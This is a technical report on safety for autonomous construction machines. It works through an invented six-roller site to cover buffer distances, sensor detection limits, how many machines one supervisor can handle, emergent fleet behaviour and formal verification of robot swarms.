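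The same arithmetic gives the size of the buffer. If a roller crosses the boundary at full speed and the system detects this at once, the roller travels 3.6 metres into the restricted area. In the Japanese trials, the makers of a driverless roller and a driverless mower each used a 2-metre buffer, and ARAV used 1 metre for a remote-controlled excavator. A 2-metre buffer would be long enough for one of the hypothetical rollers only at speeds below about 1.35 metres per second. If the sensor is a light beam across the gate, the buffer also has to allow for the person's movement, so the beam would have to be at least 8.1 metres from any roller driving towards it at full speed.

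### What the sensors detected in the Japanese trials

The 17 field trials that MLIT summarised included several detection systems. The distances are the developers' own figures from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products.

| Machine and testers | Reported detection range | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled excavator (Fujita, Sumitomo) | About 2.5 m to the sides and rear | Reflective vests and objects between 0.6 and 1.8 m above the ground; no coverage in front |
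| Driverless roller (Sakai, JIG-SAW) | Warning from 10 m in the direction of travel | One roller and a mannequin; stopping time not measured |
| Driverless mower (Kanasugi and partners) | 30 m | People at least 1 m tall |
| Remote-controlled asphalt paver (Seikitokyu, ARAV) | 22 m ahead, in a 79° arc | Range too wide for a crew working beside the machine |
| Remote-controlled excavator (Aktio, ORAM) | Six settings from 3 to 12 m | Only people carrying a tag |
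| Driverless dump truck and bulldozer (Obayashi and partners) | 70 m ahead, 25 m behind | People, and objects at least 0.7 m high |

The first system would not protect anybody from the invented rollers, because a roller and a person approaching each other close a gap of 2.5 metres in 0.7 seconds, before the brakes begin to act. The range may suit an excavator that works slowly in one place, so a buyer has to compare it with the speed and brakes of the machine that will carry the sensor. The Sakai roller is the closest match to the invented ones. It warned the mannequin, slowed down and then braked hard, which is a good sequence because slowing early shortens the final stop. Its 10-metre range would leave about 2 metres to spare on the figures above. The testers noted that they still had to try several rollers at once on a real site.

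Detection did not always work even in these tests. When the Sumitomo excavator swung towards a cone with reflective tape, it sometimes failed to stop, because detection depended on the angle between the sensor and the tape. Raising the reflector helped. The same system reliably detected the reflective vest, but that result applies only to people wearing one.

Obayashi and its partners ran 489 tests on the dump truck and bulldozer without an accident, but the machines did not consistently stop at the distance the engineers had set. The team concluded that everyone on site should treat this distance as a guide, and that removing the variation would take considerable time and money. A contractor should therefore base the separation distance on the longest stop measured, not the average. The tests were also too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in 160, even if all 489 had been attempts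 to detect a person and all had succeeded.

In 2020, MLIT drew up a test method that makes it easier to compare detection systems on construction machines. Testers divide the ground around the machine into half-metre squares and place an upright dummy in each square twice, then do the same with a crouching dummy. A square counts towards the detection area for a posture only if the system detects the dummy both times. The method also checks how often the system mistakes other objects for people. Reporting the crouching results separately is useful, but each posture gets only two attempts per square, so a scanner that detects a crouching person 70% of the time would still get credit for about half of the squares.

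Moteki, Yamaguchi and Yuta wrote in *A Study on Safety Assurance in Construction Machinery Installation* (2023) that it was unrealistic to expect a construction machine to recognise workers and their movements reliably, and that automation generally made mixed sites more dangerous. Bedrock's empty-cab excavators now work on sites where vehicles drive up to them, so at least one company has since judged the technology ready. To check that judgement, an outsider would need Bedrock's detection rates for people in different postures, at different distances and in bad weather.

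### Dust, obstructions and people near the ground

A surveyor taking a density reading often kneels, and somebody who trips in front of a roller may end up lying flat. A person lying down is perhaps 30 centimetres high, well below the lower limits of 0.6 metres for the Sumitomo excavator and 1 metre for the mower. Lowering a sensor's cut-off height may help, but it also makes the machine stop for clods and heaps of material. A low cut-off is therefore more practical on freshly rolled fill, which should be flat, than for an excavator working in broken ground.

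Dust and fog shorten the range of cameras and laser scanners. In its trial, Komatsu found that fog and changes in sunlight affected camera visibility, and concluded that work might have to stop when visibility was poor. A less drastic remedy is to slow the machines as their detection range shrinks. If dust reduces reliable detection to 5 metres, the roller in the example has to slow to about 1.2 metres per second. At its normal speed, it would still be moving at about 1.4 metres per second when it reached a person walking towards it. Adjusting speed this way requires the scanner to measure its own visibility, because a scanner that receives no echoes could treat a dust cloud as empty ground. The 2023 guideline supports the principle by suggesting that important measurements of the surroundings could feed directly into the machines' controls.

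No sensor on the roller can detect somebody hidden behind another machine. If the surveyor steps out from behind a parked roller and stands still 4 metres in front of a moving one, the moving roller stops 40 centimetres away from them. If the surveyor keeps walking towards it, the roller hits them at about 1.7 metres per second. This is more common in a fleet, because each of the six rollers blocks the others' view.

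Mast cameras and data from the other rollers' scanners can reduce the number of hidden places. Magnetic-field tags do not need a clear line of sight. In the Aktio trial, a tag stopped a swinging excavator when testers moved it close to the machine on a long pole, and when they threw it towards the machine from outside the area. The testers had imagined a worker stopping a runaway excavator this way. But tags fail when people forget them, lend them or let the battery run down. A gate that opens only for a working tag would catch most of these cases.

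With a detection range of 8 metres, rollers in neighbouring lanes would constantly stop for each other unless the software recognised them as rollers and ignored them. The software could then miss the surveyor standing next to a roller, inside the area it ignores. A cautious design would ignore only the exact outline of the other roller, based on its reported position, and treat anything outside it as a possible person.

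### Boundaries that move and people who go in

Unlike a factory fence, which stays in place for years, the edge of a fill may move every day. Under Version 1.0, the contractor must tell everyone involved in advance where and when the boundary will move. An automated site has two boundaries, the cones or fence that people see and the coordinates stored in the machines. If a crew moves the cones 5 metres inwards and nobody updates the coordinates, a roller can drive through what looks like a manned area for 2.5 seconds before reaching its stored limit. The 2023 guideline therefore requires a check that the two boundaries match before automated work begins.

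One solution is for the machine to detect the same markers that people see. The Sumitomo excavator treated reflective cones as its boundary, although it missed some. Sitech Japan, the sensor maker SICK and the contractor JDC used a stereo camera to locate cones 5 to 15 metres away to within about 30 centimetres, then shared the boundary with other machines. An operator still had to pick out the cones in the image data by hand. Knocking over a cone would also move the boundary, so stored coordinates remain useful as a second limit. NEC's team used a slower method, repeating the risk assessment after every boundary change and moving sensors and cameras where necessary.

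Even on a well-separated site, people have to enter the unmanned area for repairs and refuelling. For this work, the guideline requires the contractor to formally suspend automated operation and display a notice saying so. Workers may switch a machine between automatic and manual control only with the power off, and automated work resumes only after a test run with somebody on board. In the mower trial, only the person monitoring the machine could approach it. That person switched it from autonomous to manual driving and waited for a blue lamp before dealing with a fault.

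On Obayashi's dump truck and bulldozer, however, a blue lamp meant automatic driving. A mechanic who learned the code on the first site could walk up to a machine that was driving itself on the second. Developers in the later trials asked MLIT for standard colours, and one doubted that many people could tell the state of every company's machines from their lamps. Until a standard exists, the contractor should have all machines on a site, including hired ones, use one code, and teach it to people at the gate.

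People are at more risk when the machines restart than when they enter the area. In NEC's trial, an ordinary stop cleared by itself once its cause had gone. This is convenient after a truck has passed, but a mechanic who kneels behind a roller may disappear from the camera's view, and the roller could then restart with the mechanic still there. The control system should therefore count people in and out at the gate. On the invented site, each person could take a key from a board on the way in, and none of the six rollers could start until every key was back. If someone left with a key, the rollers would stay still and the contractor would lose some working time.

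### The accident record

Most of the available accident figures come from machines with drivers. Moteki and colleagues cite Japanese data for road works in 2017, in which about 70% of the deaths and injuries that construction machines caused involved people being caught, crushed or struck. Excavators were involved most often in these accidents, probably because they hit workers while reversing or swinging. Where people and machines share an area, removing the driver prevents such accidents only if the machine is better than the driver at detecting people.

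Moteki and colleagues therefore recommend at least one of three protections: separate areas that everyone knows about, detection of anyone or anything crossing between them, or detection by the machine itself. In every case, they also require protection against a machine that malfunctions or runs away, such as a solid fence or an emergency stop independent of the control system. This requirement goes further than the choice in section 3.3.3 of the European Regulation. If the fault is in the part of the controller that should apply the brakes, an earth bank can still stop the roller, but a working scanner cannot.

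Driverless fleets have a longer history in mining, and the best-known collisions happened at Western Australian mines. In 2014, a driverless truck collided with a water cart driven by a person. Separation by area could not have prevented this, because the water cart was working on the driverless trucks' road. Safety depended on the driver and the truck's control system predicting each other's paths, and on the truck stopping in time. In 2019, driverless trucks collided with each other. Fences and person detectors are not designed to prevent such collisions, which call for separate limits on how the machines coordinate.

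The 2014 collision is a warning for construction, especially for relay zones, because water carts, fuel trucks and dump trucks also have to enter the work area. A driver on the invented fill would need to know where the rollers are and which lanes they are about to take. The rollers would need the truck's position from a transmitter as well as from their own scanners.

Mining evidence is much weaker for people on foot. A mine can keep pedestrians off its haul roads and require almost everyone who enters to travel in a vehicle with a transmitter, and its roads often stay in the same place for months. On a construction site, surveyors, mechanics and pipe layers work on foot, and the layout may change overnight. A million hours without hitting a pedestrian on a haul road could mean that the trucks detect people well, or that people were rarely there to detect. To use such a record as evidence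 for the six rollers, a manufacturer would need to know how often people came within stopping distance of the trucks and how often the trucks stopped for them.

Some construction tasks also require people and machines to share an area. When an excavator lowers a pipe into a trench, for example, workers have to stand close by to guide it. Moteki and colleagues suggest separating people and machines in time instead, by stopping the machine while people work around it. For the surveyor on the invented fill, this would mean stopping all six rollers for each set of readings. If a set takes ten minutes and the surveyor takes four a day, the fleet loses four machine-hours out of 48 in an eight-hour shift, or about 8%. The contractor could reduce this loss by scheduling readings during refuelling, when the rollers are already stopped.

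## How many machines one person can supervise

Many stops on a driverless site require a person to check the ground and restart the machine, and one person can do this only a limited number of times an hour. Neither the European Union's Machinery Regulation nor Japan's safety rules for automated construction, as MLIT summarises them, sets a maximum number of machines per supervisor, so the manufacturer and the contractor have to justify the number themselves. California's farm machinery rule comes closest to setting a maximum, because it generally requires every moving machine to have its own operator at the controls.

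### Current ratios

One operator supervised three autonomous rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico in September, according to *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026). This project is the closest real counterpart to the invented site, though it had half as many rollers. Naruse had between four and five machines per controller, and Kajima allows up to seven of its dump trucks per controller.

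Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT) aims for one operator to manage several machines, though it does not specify how many, under a plan that software draws up from sensor data. The wider programme aims to cut the labour needed on construction sites by 30% by 2040.

Some robot developers already have higher ratios. In *HELP* (2026), a paper on training robots, two people typically supervise twelve robots. One stays on the floor, watches the robots and resets them. The other wears a virtual reality headset and takes over a robot by remote control when the floor operator or a prediction model flags it. When one of these robots makes a mistake, the usual result is presumably just a failed attempt, so six robots per person is a poor guide to how many 12-tonne rollers one person can supervise.

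### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again. Each robot takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

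fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each of the six invented rollers needs three minutes of help twice an hour. Each roller works alone for 27 minutes between interventions, so the fan-out is 27/3 + 1 = 10. One person could keep ten rollers working only if each needed help just as the supervisor finished with the previous one, and the supervisor never took a break.

*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, expresses the number of robots one person can supervise as the ratio of a robot's activity time to its interaction time. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for controlling drones, uses this ratio to choose fleet sizes. In its pilot trials, people needed about 5 seconds to launch a recharged drone, 38 seconds to handle a collision warning or lost GPS manually, and 51 seconds to replan a route. Each drone needed one of these interventions about every 263 seconds. Those times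 imply that one person could supervise roughly 9 to 12 drones.

The formula tends to overstate how many robots a person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember the state of each one. Neglect time also measures work performance, which can be very different from safety. For example, a hypothetical roller may compact its lane perfectly until it reaches a surveyor its scanner has missed. The contractor could neglect that roller for 27 minutes without losing any work, even though it may hit the surveyor within seconds.

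### Waiting for the supervisor

Together, the six rollers call for help 12 times an hour. At three minutes a call, the supervisor is busy for 36 minutes of every hour, or 60% of the time. This sounds comfortable, but calls do not arrive at even intervals, and a roller that calls while the supervisor is helping another one has to wait. A simple queueing model gives the average wait W as

W = ρs/(1 − ρ)

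where ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy and s is the average length of a call. With ρ = 0.6 and s = 3 minutes, the average wait is 4.5 minutes. A roller that kept driving at 2 metres per second for that long would travel 540 metres.

| Invented rollers | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 1.3 minutes |
| 6 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes |
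| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With six rollers, the supervisor answers 40% of calls at once, but about 16%, or roughly two calls an hour, wait more than ten minutes.

The model assumes that calls arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and that their lengths vary widely around an average of three minutes (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that one supervisor notices every call immediately and answers calls one at a time, in order, and that a waiting roller can keep making new calls. If a roller stops when it calls, that last assumption is wrong, and correcting it reduces the average wait for six rollers to about 2.2 minutes. With ten rollers, the corrected average is about 6 minutes, and two or three of them would be standing still at any time.

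The assumption of independence matters more in an emergency. If a radio mast fails and all six rollers stop at once, the last one waits 15 minutes while the supervisor deals with the others. A contractor could not predict this from the 60% figure. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, uses measurements from a single robot to estimate that one operator looking after ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It similarly warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

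Putting urgent calls first helps, but not enough. An urgent call still waits 1.8 minutes on average if the supervisor finishes the current job first. A supervisor who switches immediately still has to work out what is happening, and *FleetScape* allows about five seconds for this. In that time, two of the hypothetical rollers heading for each other would close a gap of 20 metres.

### Problems that nobody notices

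The longest delay may come before the supervisor learns of a problem and it joins the queue. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, asked 12 people to supervise four simulated military drones each. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Problems that queued behind another task waited 35 seconds on average, while problems that the operator failed to notice waited 264 seconds, even though the operator was not busy with anything else.

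Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time (WT) to the interaction time, which gives a fan-out of NT/(IT + WT) + 1. For the rollers in the invented example, a wait of 4.5 minutes reduces the fan-out from 10 to 4.6, so one person could not supervise six. With the corrected wait of 2.2 minutes, the fan-out is 6.2, so six would just be manageable. Neither figure includes any time for problems that go unnoticed.

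In the experiment, including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. It was largest with software that highlighted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed other problems. A roller supervisor who also has to optimise lanes could miss problems in the same way. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version and the simulation ran several times faster than real missions.

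Cummings and Mitchell note that supervisors can also lose awareness when their workload is low, because they become bored and complacent. Psychologists have known since Norman Mackworth's experiments with a simulated radar watch in the 1940s that people miss more rare signals as a watch goes on, often within the first half-hour. Remote robot operators still do this kind of work. *Attune* (2026), a paper on operators' attention, describes people who follow camera feeds for long periods, either continuously or while waiting for alerts. It cites research in which poorly designed interfaces drew operators' attention to the wrong things.

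Alerts also add to the supervisor's workload. Suppose each roller in the invented example also raises a false alert every ten minutes, because of dust or a clod of earth, and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to dismiss it. The supervisor is then busy 90% of the time instead of 60%, and the average wait rises from 4.5 minutes to nearly 20. Over an eight-hour shift, the supervisor dismisses 288 false alerts. If a real danger came up once a month, it would be one alert among nearly 6,000, and a supervisor used to dismissing alerts might well dismiss that one too. The manufacturer can help by grouping alerts that have the same cause, so that a failed radio mast sets off one alarm instead of six.

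### One commander, a hundred robots

The largest groups of robots that one person has directed in the field were in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Small drones and ground robots searched mock towns for objects and simulated enemies. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) firmly conclude that one person can.

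Researchers studied two commanders during the final exercise, in November 2021. On the main test days, a commander in a virtual reality headset directed 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and an algorithm used these data to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. The algorithm classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

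The commanders chose tactics, such as surveying a building, instead of steering the vehicles. Software could then select the vehicles and plan their routes. Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. The work became much harder when the commanders could not rely on the software to select vehicles, and one of them described feeling "red lined." In one test, that commander had to pick out simulated drones from real ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people nearby.

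These results are weaker evidence for construction than they appear. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and other team members watched for safety problems in the field and changed batteries. Eye tracking did not work with the headset, so visual workload, which is probably a large part of the job, was estimated from a model of one person supervising a single drone. In one episode, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, but the commander carried on giving orders and said afterwards, "We were flying blind." In half a minute, a roller moving at 2 metres per second would travel 60 metres.

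A second OFFSET team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, is more cautious about the results, noting that workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. It argues that a person giving orders one at a time cannot choose routes, resolve collisions and restore lost radio links for every aircraft before the situation changes. The OFFSET commanders could direct so many vehicles because they did not have to do all of these tasks themselves.

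DARPA's underground robot competition allowed each team only one supervisor. The team described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) had planned for very little human involvement, but at its first field event the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location of objects. The supervisor's workload increased substantially as the fleet grew, and the team had to improve the interface to reduce it.

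*Human swarm interaction overview* (Kolling, 2017) lists "neglect benevolence", where some swarms respond better if the operator lets them settle before giving another order. Taking control of one robot can also disturb the coordination of the rest. These effects are a reason to limit the orders a supervisor can give to individual robots, but not to delay a stop command.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that the timing of interventions varied with the operator's expertise and even more with the scenario. A manufacturer that tests a six-roller fleet only with its own engineers will therefore not learn how well ordinary site staff would supervise it.

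### Does supervision by exception work?

Under supervision by exception, the machines work alone and call a person only when they need help. The argument for it is that if a machine can make itself safe, waiting for a person causes delay rather than danger. If a hypothetical roller stops because it has detected the surveyor or lost its signal, a wait of 4.5 minutes wastes some working time but injures nobody. The EU Regulation supports this approach by requiring the machine to perform its own safety functions. MLIT's illustration of an automated site combines automatic stops with a human watcher who can trigger an emergency stop. If those automatic stops are dependable enough, the number of machines per supervisor depends mainly on cost.

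The opposing argument is that a person supervising too many machines only appears to be in control. A machine can send an alert only about problems it detects. The underground robots did not report their own mistakes, and a roller whose scanner misses a kneeling surveyor will not raise an alert. Somebody watching three rollers might see the surveyor on the screen, but somebody watching twelve probably would not. The 30-second veto in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment has a similar weakness, because an operator busy with another drone may let an action go ahead without considering it.

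Supervision by exception is sound for hazards that the machine detects reliably. For other hazards, assigning each supervisor fewer machines helps less than expected, because even a person supervising a single roller may react too slowly. The contractor should still limit the number of machines per supervisor, to leave time for tasks only a person can do.

### Tasks that can wait and tasks that cannot

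| Task on the invented site | Can it wait for the supervisor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping for a person or another roller | No | The roller travels 6 metres during a three-second reaction |
| Stopping when the radio link or a scanner fails | No | The supervisor may not know about the fault or be able to send an order |
| Staying away from an embankment edge | No | A late stop may leave the roller on ground that gives way |
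| Getting help for a trapped person or a fire | Only very briefly | The roller can stop and raise an alarm, but people have to do the rest |
| Checking the fill and restarting a roller | Yes | The roller is standing still |
| Arranging repairs or refuelling, or changing the work plan | Yes | A delay costs only working time |

A restart or repair can wait only if the roller has stopped in a safe state and is not blocking a rescue route. Alarms for fires and trapped people should also go straight to people on site, because the supervisor may be in another town and busy with another roller.

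### Choosing a number for one site

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) considers it impractical to define one swarm size that a person can manage, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour. A contractor therefore has to measure it. On the invented site, the contractor could start with three rollers, record every call and its length for several weeks, and plan for the busiest hour instead of the average one. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If each roller made two three-minute calls an hour, seven rollers would take up 42 minutes of the hour, or 70%, even with no false alerts.

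A ratio of machines to people also leaves out how many supervisors share the work. Two people sharing twelve rollers have the same ratio as one person with six, but in the simple queueing model a roller waits an average of 1.7 minutes instead of 4.5, because one person can answer a call while the other is busy. If two people share six rollers, the average wait falls to about 18 seconds. The two-person figures assume that both people know every roller and its surroundings well enough to take any call.

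When one of two supervisors takes a break, the other's fleet suddenly doubles. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on 34 people, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and named the colour of the one that disappeared. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, although people's workload tended to stay higher after a small reduction. Accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight or more. The task was much simpler than supervising rollers, and software could flag a missing machine. Even so, the result supports handing machines over a few at a time, or parking some until the second supervisor returns.

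## Testing and proving the behaviour of a group before work starts

A supervisor watching six rollers has little time to discover that they behave dangerously as a group, so the manufacturer has to test them together before work starts, as well as separately. Suppose two of the invented rollers meet on the only road off the fill, which is 6 metres wide. Each follows a sensible rule to pull over to the right when another machine comes close and wait for it to pass. Both pull over and wait. Neither has hit anything, but each roller is about 2 metres wide, so the gap between them is only about 2 metres, which is too narrow for an ambulance.

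One robot avoiding an obstacle can also force others in the group to move. Suppose all six rollers are working side by side with their centres 3 metres apart, and each must keep its centre at least 2.8 metres from its neighbours'. The first roller moves 2 metres towards the second to get round a parked truck. The second then has to move 1.8 metres to keep its distance, the third 1.6 metres, and so on to the sixth, which moves 1 metre. If the sixth roller was half a metre inside the edge of the unmanned area, it is now half a metre outside, although no roller moved further than its rule required.

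Both are emergent behaviours, because they result from interaction between machines and not from any single machine's rules. Designers often want such behaviour, as with the termite-inspired robots. It can also occur under a central scheduler, because each roller still avoids obstacles by its own local rules while following the scheduler's plan.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, measured a failure of this kind in five small robots meant to fetch and carry items in a public cloakroom. The robots searched a 3.7-metre-square arena at random, carried platforms to a delivery area, and avoided walls and each other. One requirement was that no robot enter a marked zone in front of the fire exit. In five 200-second trials, a robot was in that zone for an average of 73 seconds.

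A single wandering robot could also have blocked the exit, so this failure comes partly from a missing rule rather than from interaction between robots. The group effect is clearer in one of the team's simulations, where the robots were avoiding obstacles, including each other, more often than they were searching or carrying. The team warns that this could lead to livelock, in which every robot keeps moving but none makes progress.

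### Why checking every combination becomes hard

One way to test a group is to check every situation it can get into, but each added robot multiplies the number of situations. If one robot can be in 20 states, two robots have 20 × 20 = 400 joint states, and ten have 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. A computer that checked a million joint states a second would need about four months for ten robots and six and a half years for eleven.

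On these figures, six rollers have 64 million joint states, which take about a minute of computing. But 20 states describe a roller very crudely. A finer model might divide the fill into 100 × 100 squares and record each roller's square, one of four directions, and whether it is working or avoiding something. Each roller would then have 80,000 states, and six would have about 2.6 × 10²⁹ joint states. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem.

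Symbolic checkers represent large sets of states with a single formula instead of listing the states one by one. They can handle about 10¹⁵ states or more, according to *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013). With 20 states per robot, however, 10¹⁵ is only enough for eleven robots.

### Model checking a swarm rule step by step

Model checking automatically searches every possible behaviour of a simplified model. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied it to the alpha algorithm, a rule for keeping a swarm together by radio. A robot drives forward as long as it can detect enough neighbours. If it loses them, it turns round and drives back. When it finds them again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm does not bunch together.

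The first step is to turn the rule into a finite model. The team put the robots on a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap round, so a robot leaving at the top comes back at the bottom. Each robot faces one of four directions, is either driving forward or trying to rejoin, and moves one square at a time. It can detect others in the eight squares around it and needs one neighbour to count as connected. A robot moves aside if another occupies the square ahead. One robot has 200 possible states, two have 40,000 and three have 8 million.

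The team then wrote the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Every robot must be connected infinitely often, so a robot may lose contact but must always regain it later.

The model also needs a rule for when each robot moves, and the team tried four. The robots could all move at once, take turns in a fixed order, or take turns in any order as long as each moved once per round. Under the fourth rule, one robot could take any number of steps before the next one moved, as long as every robot kept getting turns.

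The checker, a program called NuSMV, then explores every path from every permitted starting position. If the requirement holds on all of them, NuSMV returns "true". If not, it prints a failing trace, a step-by-step record of one way to break the requirement. An engineer studies the trace and decides whether the rule or the model is wrong.

With two robots moving at once, the requirement held on every grid the team tried, and each check took less than a second. The requirement failed under the other three timing rules, even with two robots. Dixon and colleagues judged those failures unrealistic because real robots check for neighbours several times per step and so react almost together. The argument is reasonable, but the checker cannot confirm it, and the two-robot result depends on it.

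Three robots fail even when they all move at once. In one failing case, two robots start next to each other and head north while a third, beside them, heads south. After one step, the third loses contact. It turns round, but the other two are still in contact with each other and keep driving, so it follows them forever at the same speed, two squares behind. Neither a longer radio range nor requiring two neighbours instead of one fixed the problem. The algorithm's designer already knew of this flaw, and the team reproduced it in a separate simulation.

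The positive result covers only two identical robots that move in step on small wrap-around grids, with no sensor errors. The negative result applies more widely, because the team proved that if robots moving in step fail on one grid, and the failure does not depend on the wrap-around, it also occurs on every larger grid. The requirement would be too weak for four or more robots, since a swarm that had split into two pairs would still pass. If rollers that relay each other's stop permissions split this way, the pair out of the transmitter's reach would have to stop.

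Researchers have also applied model checking to individual working machines, including an autonomous wheel loader in a study cited by the survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025). On the invented site, model checking would suit a narrow question, such as whether the giving-way rule can ever leave two rollers waiting for each other on the exit road. If the check found that it cannot, that would settle the question for the rule as modelled, but it would not show that the rollers can detect each other or stop in time.

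### Adding probabilities

Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each change of state and calculates how likely the group is to meet a requirement. Unlike ordinary model checking, it can distinguish a failure that could happen every day from one that could happen once in a million years. However, *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which the calculation was feasible only for fewer than four robots when the model stayed close to each robot's real control software.

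In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher modelled much larger swarms by counting the robots in each state instead of tracking each robot, which is possible because the robots are identical. For ten robots with 20 states each, this cuts the number of joint states from 10¹³ to about 20 million. The team modelled 100 to 500 robots that search for food, carry it to a nest and rest. The properties they checked with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, included whether the swarm's energy would stay at or above its starting level from 2,000 seconds until the end of the run at 10,000 seconds. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.59.

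That figure covers every food-finding probability from 0 to 1 and a range of swarm sizes, so it is not a forecast for any one swarm. The model counts robots without tracking their positions and leaves out avoidance, so it cannot show whether two robots will collide. It also moves average numbers of robots between states, rounded to whole robots, which hides rare runs of bad luck. A contractor could use this method to estimate how many rollers will be waiting for the supervisor at a busy time, but not how often two of them will meet on a ramp.

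The cloakroom team used PRISM differently, taking the probabilities in its model from simulations. In the model, a robot could enter the forbidden zone as early as the eleventh step. The model's agreement with the simulations is therefore not independent confirmation. The trials with physical robots are much better evidence.

### Proofs for any number of robots

A proof for exactly six rollers does not apply if the contractor hires a seventh or sends two away for repair. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) frames the general problem as whether there is any group size at which the group can reach an unsafe state. Researchers call work on this problem parameterised verification. Checking group sizes one at a time cannot prove that every size is safe, because there is always a larger group to check.

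No computer procedure can decide, for every possible robot design, whether some group size is unsafe. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, credit this result to Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen, who published it in 1986. Such proofs use imaginary robots that each store one cell of a computer's memory, so a group of *n* robots can run any program that needs no more than *n* cells. If the group enters an unsafe state exactly when the program finishes, then deciding whether some group size is unsafe means deciding whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

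The problem is therefore undecidable in general. A particular rule may still have a proof, but no tool is guaranteed to give an answer for every rule a manufacturer might check.

For some restricted designs, researchers can find a cutoff, a group size whose result also holds for every larger group. Kouvaros and Lomuscio found one for the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid. They built a model with two ordinary robots and one abstract "crowd", which records which states the remaining robots occupy but not how many robots are in each. Their software showed that three ordinary robots can reproduce all the relevant behaviour of this model. Adding more robots therefore produces no new relevant behaviour, so the cutoff is three.

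The search for the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took another 15 seconds. Direct checking took 197 seconds for five robots and ran out of time for seven. The requirement fails for three robots and therefore for every larger swarm. A single possible path to failure is enough to break the requirement, so this result does not mean that large swarms usually lose a robot.

The proof assumes identical robots and a finite grid, and it leaves out collision avoidance, which a roller manufacturer would most want to check. Some designs have no cutoff, and the search for one may never end. Later work covers a wider range of designs. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gives cutoff procedures for three kinds of interaction. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell,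 2024) studies groups whose members combine neural networks with symbolic rules.

This mathematics is harder to apply to mixed fleets. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), a review, notes that two of the swarm methods it covers work only if all the robots behave alike. For the six rollers, the manufacturer can more simply set a maximum fleet size of six in the instructions and check every size from one to six.

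### How long testing would take

All of these proofs are about models, so somebody also has to test the real machines. How much testing is enough follows from a short calculation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour needs a test so long that machines failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

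e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/λ = 3 million hours

The invented example assumes that the protective stop meets performance level d, which has an upper limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Demonstrating this limit with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Ten machines each working 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to complete the test. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 237 years.

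Group behaviour takes even longer to test. Six rollers working together for an hour log six machine-hours but only one group-hour. At 2,000 hours a year, one fleet would need 1,500 years to log 3 million group-hours. Running fleets on ten similar sites would cut this to 150 years, but only if the software stayed the same, because an update that alters how the rollers give way would change the group behaviour being tested.

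Testers can save time by staging the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. By the same arithmetic, 3,000 staged meetings of two rollers on a ramp without a failure would support the claim that the probability of failure is below one in 1,000 per meeting. If such meetings happen once every 1,000 working hours, this corresponds to a failure rate from this cause below 10⁻⁶ per hour. At five minutes per meeting, the tests would take 250 hours. The result depends on how closely the staged meetings resemble real ones, and it does not cover situations that nobody thought to stage.

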